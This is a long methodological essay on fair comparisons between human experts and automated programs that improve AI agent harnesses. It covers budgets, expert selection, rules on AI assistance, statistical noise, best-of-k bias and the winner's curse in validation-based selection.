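A development budget also excludes the cost of running the finished agent. On three of the five *AGL-SKILL* tasks, the improved agent cost more to run than the original, even though optimisers were told to keep any increase minimal. A price limit per question, like RoboPhD's, would stop either side from raising its score by spending more than the limit on each answer.

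### Costs that only one side has

Some demands on a budget apply only to people or only to programs. People need rest, for example, and an elapsed-time limit counts that rest against their budget. The simplest solution is to stop the clock outside working hours and report the elapsed time separately.

The time a developer spends learning the experiment's tools should also not count against the budget, because a program's makers have usually adapted it to its tools before the experiment begins. Time spent reading the target agent's code should count, because reading it is part of the job and the program spends some of its dollar budget on tokens to do the same.

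Parallel copies of a program should share one budget. Otherwise a team can launch 20 copies, keep the best result and describe it as one attempt. Sharing a budget removes much of the advantage of running copies in parallel. Tsui and colleagues had some optimisers divide their $10 between two helpers working in parallel. These optimisers did worse on three of the five tasks than optimisers with the same guidance and an undivided $10, about the same on one and better on one.

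The budgets exclude the cost of a developer's years of experience and of a model's training. Both cost far more than any attempt, and no protocol could divide these costs sensibly between tasks.

### Charging for preparation or granting it free

Preparation falls between education and work, and it can take many hours. The speedrun contributor with 18 records told METR that the first took about 70 hours, mostly spent learning the code and the submission process. The six records METR asked about in detail took between 5 and 40 hours each. Counting all 70 hours toward the first record makes the contributor look very slow, while spreading them over all 18 adds less than four hours to each.

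Counting preparation toward an expert's budget measures the cost of hiring an outsider for a single job, while excluding it measures what someone who already knows the field can do, which is closer to the position of an engineer inside an AI company. Excluding it also offsets an advantage of the models, which have already read much of the relevant literature in training. Jaffe and Sherburn excluded preparation from the budget and paid each expert for 4 to 16 hours of reading before the task began.

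People may start solving the problem while the clock is stopped. Jaffe and Sherburn limited this risk by giving their experts only a high-level summary of the problem during the reading period. Similarly, a protocol for harness editing could give developers a fixed number of untimed hours for general reading and for practising with the tools on a different agent. The clock would start when they first saw the agent whose harness they were to edit. The program should have access to any notes the organisers give the developers. The published results should still include the untimed hours, so that readers who think they should count can add them back.

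### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. An expert and an agent improve the same system, which starts at a score of 0.30. The expert charges $120 an hour, works from nine to five and tests a new version after every two hours of work. The agent works without a break and produces and tests a new version every half hour, using $5 of tokens each time. Each evaluation costs $10, whether the expert or the agent runs it. The scores are measured on a held-out test set, using the version each would have submitted at that point.

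| Optimiser | Evaluations | Elapsed time | Money spent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 4 | 8 hours | $1,000 | 0.46 |
| Expert | 8 | 32 hours | $2,000 | 0.58 |
| Agent | 8 | 4 hours | $120 | 0.44 |
| Agent | 16 | 8 hours | $240 | 0.50 |
| Agent | 64 | 32 hours | $960 | 0.55 |
| Agent | 128 | 64 hours | $1,920 | 0.56 |

Each budget below picks out the latest version in the table that falls within the limit.

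| Budget | Expert | Agent | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 evaluations | 0.58 | 0.44 | Expert |
| 8 hours elapsed | 0.46 | 0.50 | Agent |
| 32 hours elapsed | 0.58 | 0.55 | Expert |
| $1,000 | 0.46 | 0.55 | Agent |
| $2,000 | 0.58 | 0.56 | Expert |

Whether the agent or the expert does better depends on the unit used to measure the budget and on the budget's size. Size matters because the agent improves quickly and then levels off, while the expert starts slowly but keeps improving.

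Assumptions about costs matter just as much. If the expert had also spent eight hours reading the code before the clock started, charging for those hours would add $960, so only the first four evaluations would fit into the $2,000 budget and the agent would win by 0.56 to 0.46. If the expert instead charged $50 an hour and the reading time were not charged, the whole two-day attempt would cost $880 and the expert would win with a $1,000 budget as well.

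### Recording every resource

Organisers can avoid much of this problem by recording what each side has used whenever it saves a version. METR (2026), in a separate note on measuring agents' ability, treats the score as a function of expenditure, with one curve for people and one for agents. It recommends counting all expenditure, including salaries, tokens and the cost of running experiments. If organisers publish both curves, readers who care about deadlines can compare them at eight hours, and those who care about cost can do so at $2,000.

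For harness editing, the log should record evaluation calls, samples, tokens used by the optimiser and the target agent, any GPU time, elapsed time, working hours and preparation. It should keep these as raw quantities alongside a dated price list, so that anyone can recalculate the dollar totals when wages or token prices change.

The saved versions also need test scores, which the organisers should measure only after the attempt has ended. VeRO's main study ran the test set only on the first version and the one with the best validation score, so its published results don't give a full curve. Scoring the other versions can be expensive. At $180 per pass, testing ten saved versions of the Terminal-Bench agent once each would cost $1,800.

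The score curve from one long attempt is also an imperfect guide to how a shorter attempt would score. METR notes that people plan differently for a day than for a week, and that an agent's strategy can also depend on the budget it expects, though METR does not know how large this effect is. In the invented example, the agent scored 0.44 after eight evaluations in an attempt that allowed 128, and an agent that knew it had only eight might have used them more carefully. Organisers should therefore tell both sides the budget and the scoring rule at the start, and run separate attempts at any shorter budget that matters for their conclusion.

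## Choosing experts and deciding which AI tools they may use

Given the same 40-hour budget, a developer who has built agents for two years will do better than one who has never seen an agent's logs, and either may do better with a coding agent. A protocol therefore has to define who counts as an expert and list the AI tools they may use.

### Which people count as experts

"Human performance" on harness editing could mean the performance of several kinds of people. An average developer writes software for a living but may never have built an agent. A qualified specialist has built and debugged agents and can pass an agreed test of that skill. The best available specialist is the strongest person the organisers can find and hire. Organisers could also hire a team of specialists, who would share one budget.

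The choice of experts depends on what the comparison is for. A company that wants to know whether a program could take over harness tuning from its engineers needs to compare it with qualified specialists. A company with no such engineers might care more about average developers, since they would otherwise do the work. Showing that a program exceeds human ability requires comparing it with the best specialists, and probably a team of them. Beating the average score of qualified specialists isn't enough, because some of them will have scored well above that average.

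General tests of AI ability often need a much broader sample of people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes testing AI systems on ten cognitive faculties, such as memory, attention and reasoning. The human baseline is a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. People and AI systems get the same instructions, response format and external tools. The result for each faculty is the percentage of people the system outperforms.

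This makes sense for attention or memory, which everyone uses, but not for harness editing. Most adults cannot program, so most of the sample would return the starting agent unchanged and score a lift of zero. A program that fixed a single bug would outperform nearly all of them, so its percentile would not show how it compares with people who do this work. A specialist sample solves that problem, but its results apply only to specialists.

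Some of the framework is still useful with specialists, especially the rule about equal conditions and showing where a program ranks among individual people. With ten specialists, that rank is crude because each person accounts for ten percentage points. Burnell and colleagues also warn that the uncertainty around the top score in a sample is difficult to quantify. Organisers who want the best available specialist should therefore choose that person beforehand, based on past work, since the person who scores highest may only have been the luckiest.

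Differences between skilled people can be large enough to change a study's result. METR publishes "time horizons", which estimate how long a task can be, in skilled human working time, before an AI model fails half the time. The human times are averages over successful attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that if those times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A ten-hour horizon could then be anything from about 4 to 23 hours. The trend was much less affected, with the estimated doubling time changing by less than 10% in every variation.

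ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people had worked on the harder tasks, which would be another source of bias. The same bias could easily arise in a harness study if organisers gave the most difficult target agent to their most impressive recruit. They can prevent this by assigning experts to target agents at random, or by having every expert work on every agent.

When experts work as a team, their hours should be added together, so two specialists working 20 hours each count as 40 hours. Parallel copies of a program should likewise share one budget. The specialists will lose some time explaining things to each other, but one can read logs while the other writes code. A team is the natural comparison for a program that divides its work among several agents.

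### Finding specialists and testing their skill

Degrees and years of experience are poor ways to identify people who are good at improving agents, because the job is new. Someone with a doctorate in machine learning may never have written the loop that lets a model call tools, while a web developer with no research background may have deployed several agents.

A work sample is a more direct test. Organisers could give each candidate a small agent with a few planted faults, such as a tool request that arrives in the wrong format, and two hours to improve it. They would score the repaired agent on questions the candidate had not seen. Organisers should set the pass mark before anyone looks at the results, and publish how many people applied and how many passed, because "twelve of 60 applicants passed this test" describes a sample much better than "experienced engineers".

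The screening scores should not count towards the baseline, because some people will pass partly by luck. The work sample should also use the same rules on AI tools as the main task, since someone who passes with a coding agent's help may struggle without it, and the reverse can also happen.

The untimed practice on a different agent follows the screening and can end once each person can read a log, make an edit, request an evaluation and restore an earlier version without help. How closely the practice task should resemble the real one depends on the program. If its makers tuned its instructions on multi-step question answering, it would be fair to let people practise on that kind of task too.

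### Pay, prior exposure and dropout

A program will usually keep working on its goal until it runs out of budget, but a person paid a flat hourly rate may have little reason to keep trying after the first decent improvement. Part of each expert's pay should therefore depend on their score on the held-out test set. A bonus based on the validation score would reward people for submitting whichever version scored highest by chance.

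The bonus structure also affects which changes experts try. Suppose a safe edit always adds 0.10 to the score, while a risky redesign adds 0.30 one time in four and otherwise adds nothing. The redesign adds only 0.075 on average, so an expert whose bonus is proportional to lift should choose the safe edit. But if the only bonus is a prize for the best of ten participants, the redesign is the better choice, because someone else's redesign will probably succeed and beat the safe edit. A contest prize would therefore lower the average score while raising the best one. Organisers who plan to report an average should pay in proportion to lift.

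The basic rate of pay affects who signs up. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a METR study of how AI tools affect software developers. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and the researchers believe this changed which developers took part. A harness study with a low rate would probably lose the people most in demand, who are likely to be among the best.

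Prior exposure to the benchmark is harder to handle. A developer who has built an agent for the public GAIA leaderboard could reproduce most of its design from memory in an afternoon, so their score would reflect months of work not included in the budget. But excluding everyone who knows GAIA would remove many of the people best qualified to improve agents, and the language model inside the program may well have been trained on descriptions of the same leaderboard entries. A new or private set of tasks avoids much of this problem for both the experts and the model. Organisers who have to use a public benchmark can ask each expert about earlier work on it and report the results with and without the experts who had done such work.

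The results also have to include experts who quit. If ten people start, six finish with an average lift of 0.20, and four give up after reaching 0.02, the average is 0.20 among those who finished and about 0.13 among all ten. Leaving out the four would make the task look easier for people than it was. In the reanalysis of METR's data, accounting for failed human attempts raised the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%.

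Harness editing has an advantage when an expert leaves halfway, because the software saves every version and the organisers can score the latest one. They should count that score in the main result, record the reason for leaving, and show separately how the result changes if they exclude people who left because of illness or a clash with other work.

Conflicts of interest can push the baseline either way. Employees of a company that sells an optimiser know that the company benefits from a weak human score, and even a blind review of the final code can't correct for an expert who did not try. Researchers who doubt that programs can do the job might try unusually hard if they served as their own experts. In-house experts may also know the evaluation software far better than outsiders. Organisers should recruit from outside the teams that built the program and the benchmark, or at least publish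 who employs each expert.

### What a study should publish about its experts

Many published human baselines leave out most of this information. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle both images and text. A language model located the relevant passages, and an author checked them. Of the reports, 49 gave a human baseline, and 47 of those gave a numerical score. Only one stated a time limit for the people who took the test.

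Most of these benchmarks are very different from harness editing, but the same problem has arisen more widely. In *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines used in evaluations of large AI models. They concluded that the methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to compare people and AI reliably, and proposed a checklist for designing, running and reporting such baselines.

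STREAM, a standard for AI companies' reports on how they tested their models, has a shorter set of requirements. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed it in consultation with 23 experts and present it in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. They wrote it for benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge, where the worry is that a model could help someone make a weapon. They expect it would be fairly easy to extend to other subjects, including AI self-improvement.

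STREAM has three requirements for a human baseline. The right-hand column applies them to harness editing.

| STREAM requirement | What a harness study would report |
|---|---|
| Describe the sample and how it was recruited | Definition of expert, numbers who applied and passed, employers, earlier work on the benchmark |
| Give performance statistics and any differences from the AI's test | Each person's score, dropouts, and differences in tools, information or budget |
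| Describe how human performance was elicited | Practice, pay, working conditions and the AI tools allowed |

Researchers who report results without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and offer another point of comparison. Many studies of automated optimisers could meet at least this standard.

STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a study could meet every requirement with a badly chosen sample. Following the standard also takes some effort. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compared three companies' reports from spring 2025 against STREAM and found noticeable gaps. One of the weaker areas across the industry was describing the conditions in which models were tested.

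STREAM also excludes randomised trials in which some people get AI help and others do not. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives 33 guidelines for such trials. It recommends that researchers state which population their result is meant to describe, including whether participants were novices or experts and whether they were used to working with AI. Familiarity with AI is worth reporting because two equally skilled engineers may differ greatly in how well they direct a coding agent.

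### PaperBench's human baseline from 2025

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenAI benchmark in which AI agents try to reproduce the results of machine learning papers by writing the code from scratch. Its eight human participants had a doctorate in machine learning or were studying for one. They worked part-time over four weeks and were allowed to use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot.

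The main comparison covers three papers. After 48 hours of work, the human experts scored 41.4%, counting the best of three attempts at each paper. OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6% on the same papers. The model led early on, but the experts overtook it after about a day of work.

This baseline is more informative than most because it includes the participants' qualifications, the hours they worked and the tools they could use. It is also very small. TasteVal's sample of 24 experts is three times as large, and even there one or two unusually good people could affect an average. Doctoral training is a reasonable qualification for reproducing research papers but would be a weaker one for repairing an agent's tools.

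The 41.4% score is now mainly of historical interest, because people with advanced training achieved it using the assistants available around the start of 2025. They would probably score higher with a current coding agent, perhaps by a large margin, and o1 is an old model. Citing 41.4% as "human performance on PaperBench" without the date would therefore be misleading.

### Three rules for AI assistance

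Professional developers now use AI so widely that a protocol must specify which AI tools experts may use. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities often refer to human or expert performance without specifying whether those people have AI help. Organisers can ban AI, give everyone the same assistant, or let experts use their normal tools.

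| Rule | Question it answers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | What can skilled people achieve unaided? | Many developers refuse to take part, and others may use AI anyway |
| One assistant for everyone | What can experts achieve with this particular model? | Some participants will be unfamiliar with it |
| Each expert's usual tools | What would a company get by hiring a professional now? | The tools differ between people and are hard to reproduce |

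A baseline in which experts use no AI tools compares the program with human skill alone. It also goes out of date slowly, since a new model release does not directly change what people can do without AI.

A baseline from experts working without AI is increasingly hard to obtain. A METR study with data from February to June 2025 found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, and Becker and colleagues report that significantly more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The researchers think this probably made AI look less helpful than it was, since the people who benefit most from it were more likely to decline. In a harness study, the remaining volunteers might be unusually good at working without AI, in which case their average would overstate what a typical specialist can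 do without it.

A ban also needs a precise definition, because code editors complete lines automatically and search engines put AI summaries above their results. An expert improving an agent also has access to the agent's language model as part of the task, and could ask it to explain an error message. Organisers would have to log calls to that model, and record the screen or provide a locked-down computer, to be reasonably sure that nobody had broken the ban.

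**One assistant for everyone.** This rule removes differences in subscriptions and tools. It is especially informative when the assistant uses the same language model as the automated optimiser, because the organisers can then measure what the person adds. Let $L_E$ be the lift an expert achieves alone, $L_M$ the lift the model achieves alone, and $L_{EM}$ the lift they achieve together under the same budget. Three differences answer three separate questions:

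- $L_M - L_E$ is the model's advantage over an unaided expert.
- $L_{EM} - L_E$ is how much the model helps the expert.
- $L_{EM} - L_M$ is how much the expert adds to the model.

In an invented example, an expert alone achieves a lift of 0.15, the model alone 0.20, and the two together 0.26. The model beats the unaided expert by 0.05 but trails the assisted expert by 0.06, so the claim that AI outperforms experts would be true only of experts working without the model.

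*Cyborg evals*, an essay on testing people and models together, suggests tracking the performance gap between the model alone and a person using it. If the model does just as well alone, the person is no longer contributing to that task. The assisted person can even do worse than the model alone. *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of creative work in which experts got worse results when they let a language model write the content, apparently because they stayed too close to its draft. Non-experts who used the model only for feedback came closer to expert quality.

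Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI research focuses too much on whether systems can replace people and should put more effort into measuring how well people and AI work together. They would still keep tests of AI alone, because those answer a different question. Both results are useful for automated improvement. A company needs $L_M$ to decide whether to leave a program running overnight, and $L_{EM} - L_M$ to decide whether to keep an engineer on the project.

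Experts need practice with the AI assistant, and the tokens it uses have to count towards their budget. Organisers also have to decide how much of the work an expert may delegate. An expert who pastes in the task description and accepts every edit is running the automated optimiser by hand, and their score mostly measures the model. A transcript of each session would show how often this happened.

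Letting experts use their usual tools is the most realistic choice for a company deciding between a program and a professional, because a hired engineer would also use software. Experts also don't have to learn an unfamiliar assistant. But the experiment can't distinguish whether a high score came from an excellent engineer or an expensive subscription. Working hours also become less reliable. Becker and colleagues could not measure time properly for developers who ran several agents at once, because each developer's hour was spread over several jobs.

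The scores of Manglik and colleagues' engineers, who all had an AI coding assistant, also belong with the assisted baselines.

If organisers can afford only one group of experts, giving them all the same fixed AI assistant is usually the best choice. Recruiting is easier than it would be under a ban on AI tools, and other researchers can repeat the study for as long as the model remains available. The main exception is a study meant to describe current professional practice, which should let experts use their own tools and record what they used.

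### METR's pilot with two assistants

The choice of AI assistant can make a large difference to what people achieve in a working day. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a METR research note by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud (30 November 2026), reports a pilot in which every participant had to make a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) run as fast as possible. The researchers randomly assigned each person to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and allowed eight hours of active human time.

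With Fable 5, people needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. If $P(t)$ is performance after $t$ hours of human work, the comparison finds the time $t^*$ at which the two are equal:

$$P_{\text{Fable}}(t^*) = P_{\text{Opus}}(8), \qquad \text{speed-up} = \frac{8}{t^*} = \frac{8}{4.4} \approx 1.8$$

The speed-up of 1.8 is a ratio of working times, so it does not mean the Fable 5 users' scripts ran 1.8 times as fast. Progress on this kind of task usually slows once the obvious savings are gone. A small difference in the final scripts could therefore correspond to hours of work, and the ratio might be quite different if the comparison point were two hours or forty hours.

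The design has two strengths. Random assignment kept the researchers from giving the better model to the better people, although in a small experiment one group can still be stronger by chance. Everyone also had an AI assistant, so nobody had to agree to work without one, which avoids the recruitment problem in METR's study of developers.

But the pilot can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI, because no participants worked unaided. The 4.4 and eight hours are human time only, so they don't show which group used more tokens or finished sooner by the clock. The pilot also had only one task, with a result that is easy to measure. Research with a vaguer goal, where people spend more time deciding what to try, might benefit less from a better coding model. METR describes its notes as unpolished and says they go through less review than its full research posts, so 1.8 is best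 treated as a first estimate.

### Why an assisted baseline needs a date

The pilot also shows how quickly an assisted baseline can go out of date. Suppose a program working alone had produced a script that ran exactly as fast as the Opus 4.6 users' final result. The same script would match a full day of work by experts using Opus 4.6, but just over half a day of work by experts using Fable 5.

A new model can improve both the automated optimiser and the expert's AI assistant, since both may run on it. If researchers update only the optimiser and keep comparing it with last year's assisted experts, the optimiser will seem to be overtaking people, but some or all of the apparent gain may come from giving only one side the newer model. A fair comparison would update both or neither.

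A published baseline should include the dates of the attempts, the exact model version, the coding tool and its settings. Organisers should also keep the model version fixed throughout the study. If the provider changed it halfway through, people who started later would use a different assistant, and the average would combine results from two versions without representing either.

Repeating the measurement for each release is expensive. *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, an essay posted on LessWrong, estimates about $10,000 per new model for 50 tasks that each take an assisted engineer an hour, and perhaps ten times as much with experts in a field such as AI research. For harness editing, hiring ten specialists for two days each would cost about $19,000 before model fees, at the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn used.

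It would be cheaper to repeat the full baseline only occasionally and use a small randomised comparison like METR's in between. When a new model comes out, a few experts would work on the same target agent with the old assistant and a few with the new one. The difference between the two groups' results would give a rough estimate of how far the baseline had moved. Organisers would have to run the comparison soon after the release, before the provider withdraws the old model.

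## How many attempts to run and how to score them

Comparing a few experts who use an old assistant with a few who use a new one gives only a rough estimate of the difference between the assistants, because two groups of people would score differently even with the same assistant. Comparisons between experts and programs have the same problem. The number of attempts organisers need depends on how much scores vary by chance and what causes the variation.

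### Four sources of variation

Suppose several experts each improve the same agent, and the organisers score the results on a held-out test set. Experts differ in skill, so a different group would have produced a different average score. Any one expert might also do better or worse on another day, depending on which idea they tried first. The finished agent can answer the same question differently when it runs again. The test set is also only a sample of possible questions.

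A standard error is the typical distance between a measured value and the true one. For an agent that answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, with one run per question, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

VeRO's retail task has 115 test questions. For an agent that scores 0.55, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45 / 115} = 0.046$, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.64.

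This figure combines luck in the choice of questions with luck in the agent's answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two. If $A(x, \epsilon)$ is the score on question $x$ in run $\epsilon$, then

$$\text{Var}[A] = \text{Var}_x\big[\mathbb{E}_\epsilon[A]\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big]$$

Test scores vary partly because some questions are harder than others (*data noise*) and partly because the model can answer the same question in several ways (*prediction noise*). Running the whole test five times and averaging the scores cuts the variance from prediction noise to a fifth but leaves the variance from data noise unchanged.

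Those five runs leave the standard error at 4.6 points if the agent always passes the same 55% of the retail questions, but reduce it to 2.1 points if the agent has a 55% chance of passing each question. The standard error for a real agent is somewhere between the two.

A common mistake is to treat the 575 results as answers to 575 different questions, which gives 2.1 points in every case. The correct method groups ("clusters") the repeated runs of each question, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the formulas. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for this analysis, reports that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as naive ones. The problem seems widespread. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis by Messing that found the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines to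 be 40% to 60% too small.

For an average over several experts, all four sources matter. If $m$ experts make one attempt each, and the organisers run each final agent $R$ times on the same $n$ questions, the variance of the average is roughly

$$\text{Var}(\bar{Y}) \approx \frac{\sigma_{\text{expert}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{attempt}}^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{m\,n\,R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{question}}^2}{n}$$

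If eight experts' results have a standard deviation of 10 points, scoring uses five runs on 115 questions, and data noise equals prediction noise, the combined standard error is 4.9 points. The experts and their attempts contribute a standard error of 3.5 points, the questions 3.3 and the repeated runs 0.5. Hiring more experts would not reduce the error from the questions, because all the experts' results would be scored on the same ones.

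With one attempt per expert, organisers cannot tell a skilled person from a lucky one. A second attempt at the same agent would not help much because, as Wang notes, people cannot completely forget what they thought before. A program can start again with no memory of its last attempt. One attempt per expert is enough for comparing averages, but to rank individual experts, organisers should have each of them improve several different agents.

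### Why the best attempt is a misleading summary

The VeRO configuration that averaged 0.51 over three retail attempts had a best score of 0.72, so the other two attempts averaged about 0.40, barely above the starting score of 0.38. The 0.72 probably came from a much better design and not just lucky scoring. When Ursekar and colleagues ran that version with other language models, it raised the score from 0.55 to 0.79 with GPT-4.1 and from 0.59 to 0.81 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

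A reader who saw only the 0.72 would expect far too much from the next attempt. Reporting the highest score among $k$ attempts is called best-of-$k$, and its effect is easy to calculate when scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. For two scores, the larger one equals their midpoint plus half the distance between them. The midpoint is $\mu$ on average, and the average distance is $2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, so

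$$\mathbb{E}[\max(X_1, X_2)] = \mu + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx \mu + 0.56\,\sigma$$

For larger $k$, let $\Phi(z)$ be the chance that a standard normal value falls below $z$, and $\varphi(z)$ its density. The chance that all $k$ values fall below $z$ is $\Phi(z)^k$. Differentiating this gives the density of the maximum, and the expected maximum is

$$\kappa_k = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z \, k\, \varphi(z)\, \Phi(z)^{k-1}\, dz$$

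The right-hand column applies this to attempts with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10.

| Attempts | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.64 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 0.71 |

Suppose that experts and a program both have this distribution of scores. The best of two experts would score 0.56 on average, and the mean of six program attempts would be 0.50, so the experts would appear to lead by 6 points. If the program's makers reported the best of 32 attempts, the program would appear to lead by 15 points. TasteVal has a mismatch that favors the experts, because Jaffe and Sherburn take the best expert attempt on each task but average six model runs.

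Comparing means with means avoids the problem. If only the higher of two experts' scores is available, researchers can estimate the program's best of two from its six attempts by taking the higher score in each of the 15 possible pairs and averaging. In an invented example with scores of 0.40, 0.42, 0.45, 0.50, 0.53 and 0.64, the mean is 0.49 and the average best of two is 0.54, which is the figure to compare with the experts' result. This corrects the bias, but the uncertainty is still large when the human figure comes from only two people.

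If a company plans to run a program 32 times and keep the best result, all 32 runs count towards one budget. The company also has to choose the best result without looking at the test scores, because it won't have test answers for its real work.

### Choosing a version on a few validation questions

An optimiser also takes a maximum within a single attempt, whenever it keeps the version with the highest validation score. The retail task has only 20 validation questions. Suppose an optimiser produces eight versions and each has a true accuracy of 0.38, so that none is better than the starting agent. The standard error of one version's validation score is

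$$\sqrt{\frac{0.38 \times 0.62}{20}} \approx 0.109$$

The best of eight scores exceeds the true accuracy by $1.42 \times 0.109 \approx 0.15$ on average. Even with no real improvement, the optimiser would record a rise from 0.38 to about 0.53, which is only three more correct answers.

This calculation assumes that the versions' errors are independent, but versions of one agent tend to pass and fail the same questions. An easy set of questions therefore raises all their scores together and does not help any one of them win. If the correlation between their scores were 0.5, the apparent gain would fall to about 11 points.

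Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the size of the effect in practice. They had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for sorting questions into categories, classifying banking requests and solving maths problems. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instructions on a fixed set of selection questions. They also set aside 600 other questions that the loop never used.

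The final score on the selection questions was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on unused questions when there were 16 selection questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when there were 256. Validation scores overstate the results of established methods too. With 16 questions, they overstated the gains of GEPA, the prompt-evolving method, by as much as 26 points.

Larger selection sets made the scores more accurate, but the real gains from the chosen instructions grew with set size only on question sorting, not on maths. Stricter rules for accepting a new version, including significance tests, did no better over whole runs than accepting any version with a higher score. The reason may be that good candidates were scarce. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4% to 39% of later rewrites were improvements.

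A version that wins by luck may also lead the loop to reject real improvements, because later versions have to beat its inflated score on the same questions. Hu and Tang found patterns consistent with this, but could not establish how many good versions the loop rejected for this reason.

An optimiser that chooses poorly on validation data submits a worse agent than the best one it found, but the final test score can still be unbiased because the test questions played no part in the choice. In the TasteVal transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts guarded against poor choices by using their first experiment to measure how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignoring any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Handling noise well is part of an expert's skill, so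 a protocol that automatically repeated every validation run would remove some of the experts' advantage.

### Re-validation and paired scoring

Once organisers have settled on the winning version, they can measure it again with fresh runs so that its score doesn't include the luck that helped it win. METR applied this method, called re-validation, to the results of its speedrun study.

Running the chosen version again on the same questions corrects for lucky answers in earlier runs, but not for a prompt that happens to suit those questions. Only new questions can correct for that. This limit applies to VeRO's GAIA task, where the 87 validation questions are also used for the reported score.

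*Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) has a method for cases where no new questions are left. The paper tested whether a prompt optimiser had thrown away better prompts than the one it returned. It covered 12 runs on detecting toxic text in several languages, each with 5 to 17 alternative prompts, and scored all the prompts on 1,000 test examples. The best alternative appeared to beat the returned prompt by 0.021. The paper then picked the best alternative on one half of the examples and measured its advantage on the other half, averaging over 200 random splits with each half used in both roles. The advantage became −0.001, so the apparent advantage had come entirely from choosing the highest of several noisy scores.

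Re-validation removes a bias, but the new measurement has its own error. When Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 unused questions, they no longer overstated the gain on average, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

Scoring both systems on the same questions reduces this error at no extra cost. The comparison then depends only on the questions where their results differ. If $q$ is the share of questions where one system passes and the other fails, and $\Delta$ is the difference between their scores, the standard error of the difference is

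$$\text{SE}(\Delta) = \sqrt{\frac{q - \Delta^2}{n}}$$

In VeRO's Terminal-Bench case study, one round of edits gained ten tasks and lost seven out of 89, a net improvement of three tasks, or 3.4 points. The results differed on 17 tasks, so $q$ is 0.19 and the standard error is 4.6 points. Ignoring the pairing would have given a standard error of 7.0 points. Even with pairing, an improvement of 3.4 points is well within the range of chance.

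Pairing helps most when researchers also average over repeated runs. Wang gives the example of two models that each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems. With one run each and no pairing, their scores have to differ by 11 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging helped so much because prediction noise was larger than data noise in paired comparisons for most of the evaluations Wang examined.

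These methods can show that one finished agent is better than another, but not that experts in general are better than a program. The general claim depends on how much experts differ from each other, and scoring one expert's agent many times doesn't measure that.

### What happens when failed attempts are left out

METR bases the human times behind its time horizons only on successful attempts, which makes difficult tasks look quicker than they are.

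Suppose four people have up to eight hours for a task. Two finish, after three hours and five hours, and the others are still working when time runs out. The average of the successful attempts is four hours. If everyone has the same constant chance of finishing in any hour, a better estimate divides all the hours worked by the number of people who finished:

$$\frac{3 + 5 + 8 + 8}{2} = 12 \text{ hours}$$

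A model that completes this task should get credit for something that takes people much longer than four hours. The estimate of 12 hours assumes that the chance of finishing stays constant over time, and it would be too low if the two people who didn't finish had no idea how to proceed.

The bias is much smaller in METR's real data, where it is the source of the 28% to 47% rise in time horizons that ErnestScribbler calculated in November 2026. METR also treats each human time as exact, although many are averages of only a few attempts and some are estimates for tasks that nobody completed. Including that uncertainty widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Measured human times are especially scarce for long tasks. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 update (2026) had them for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

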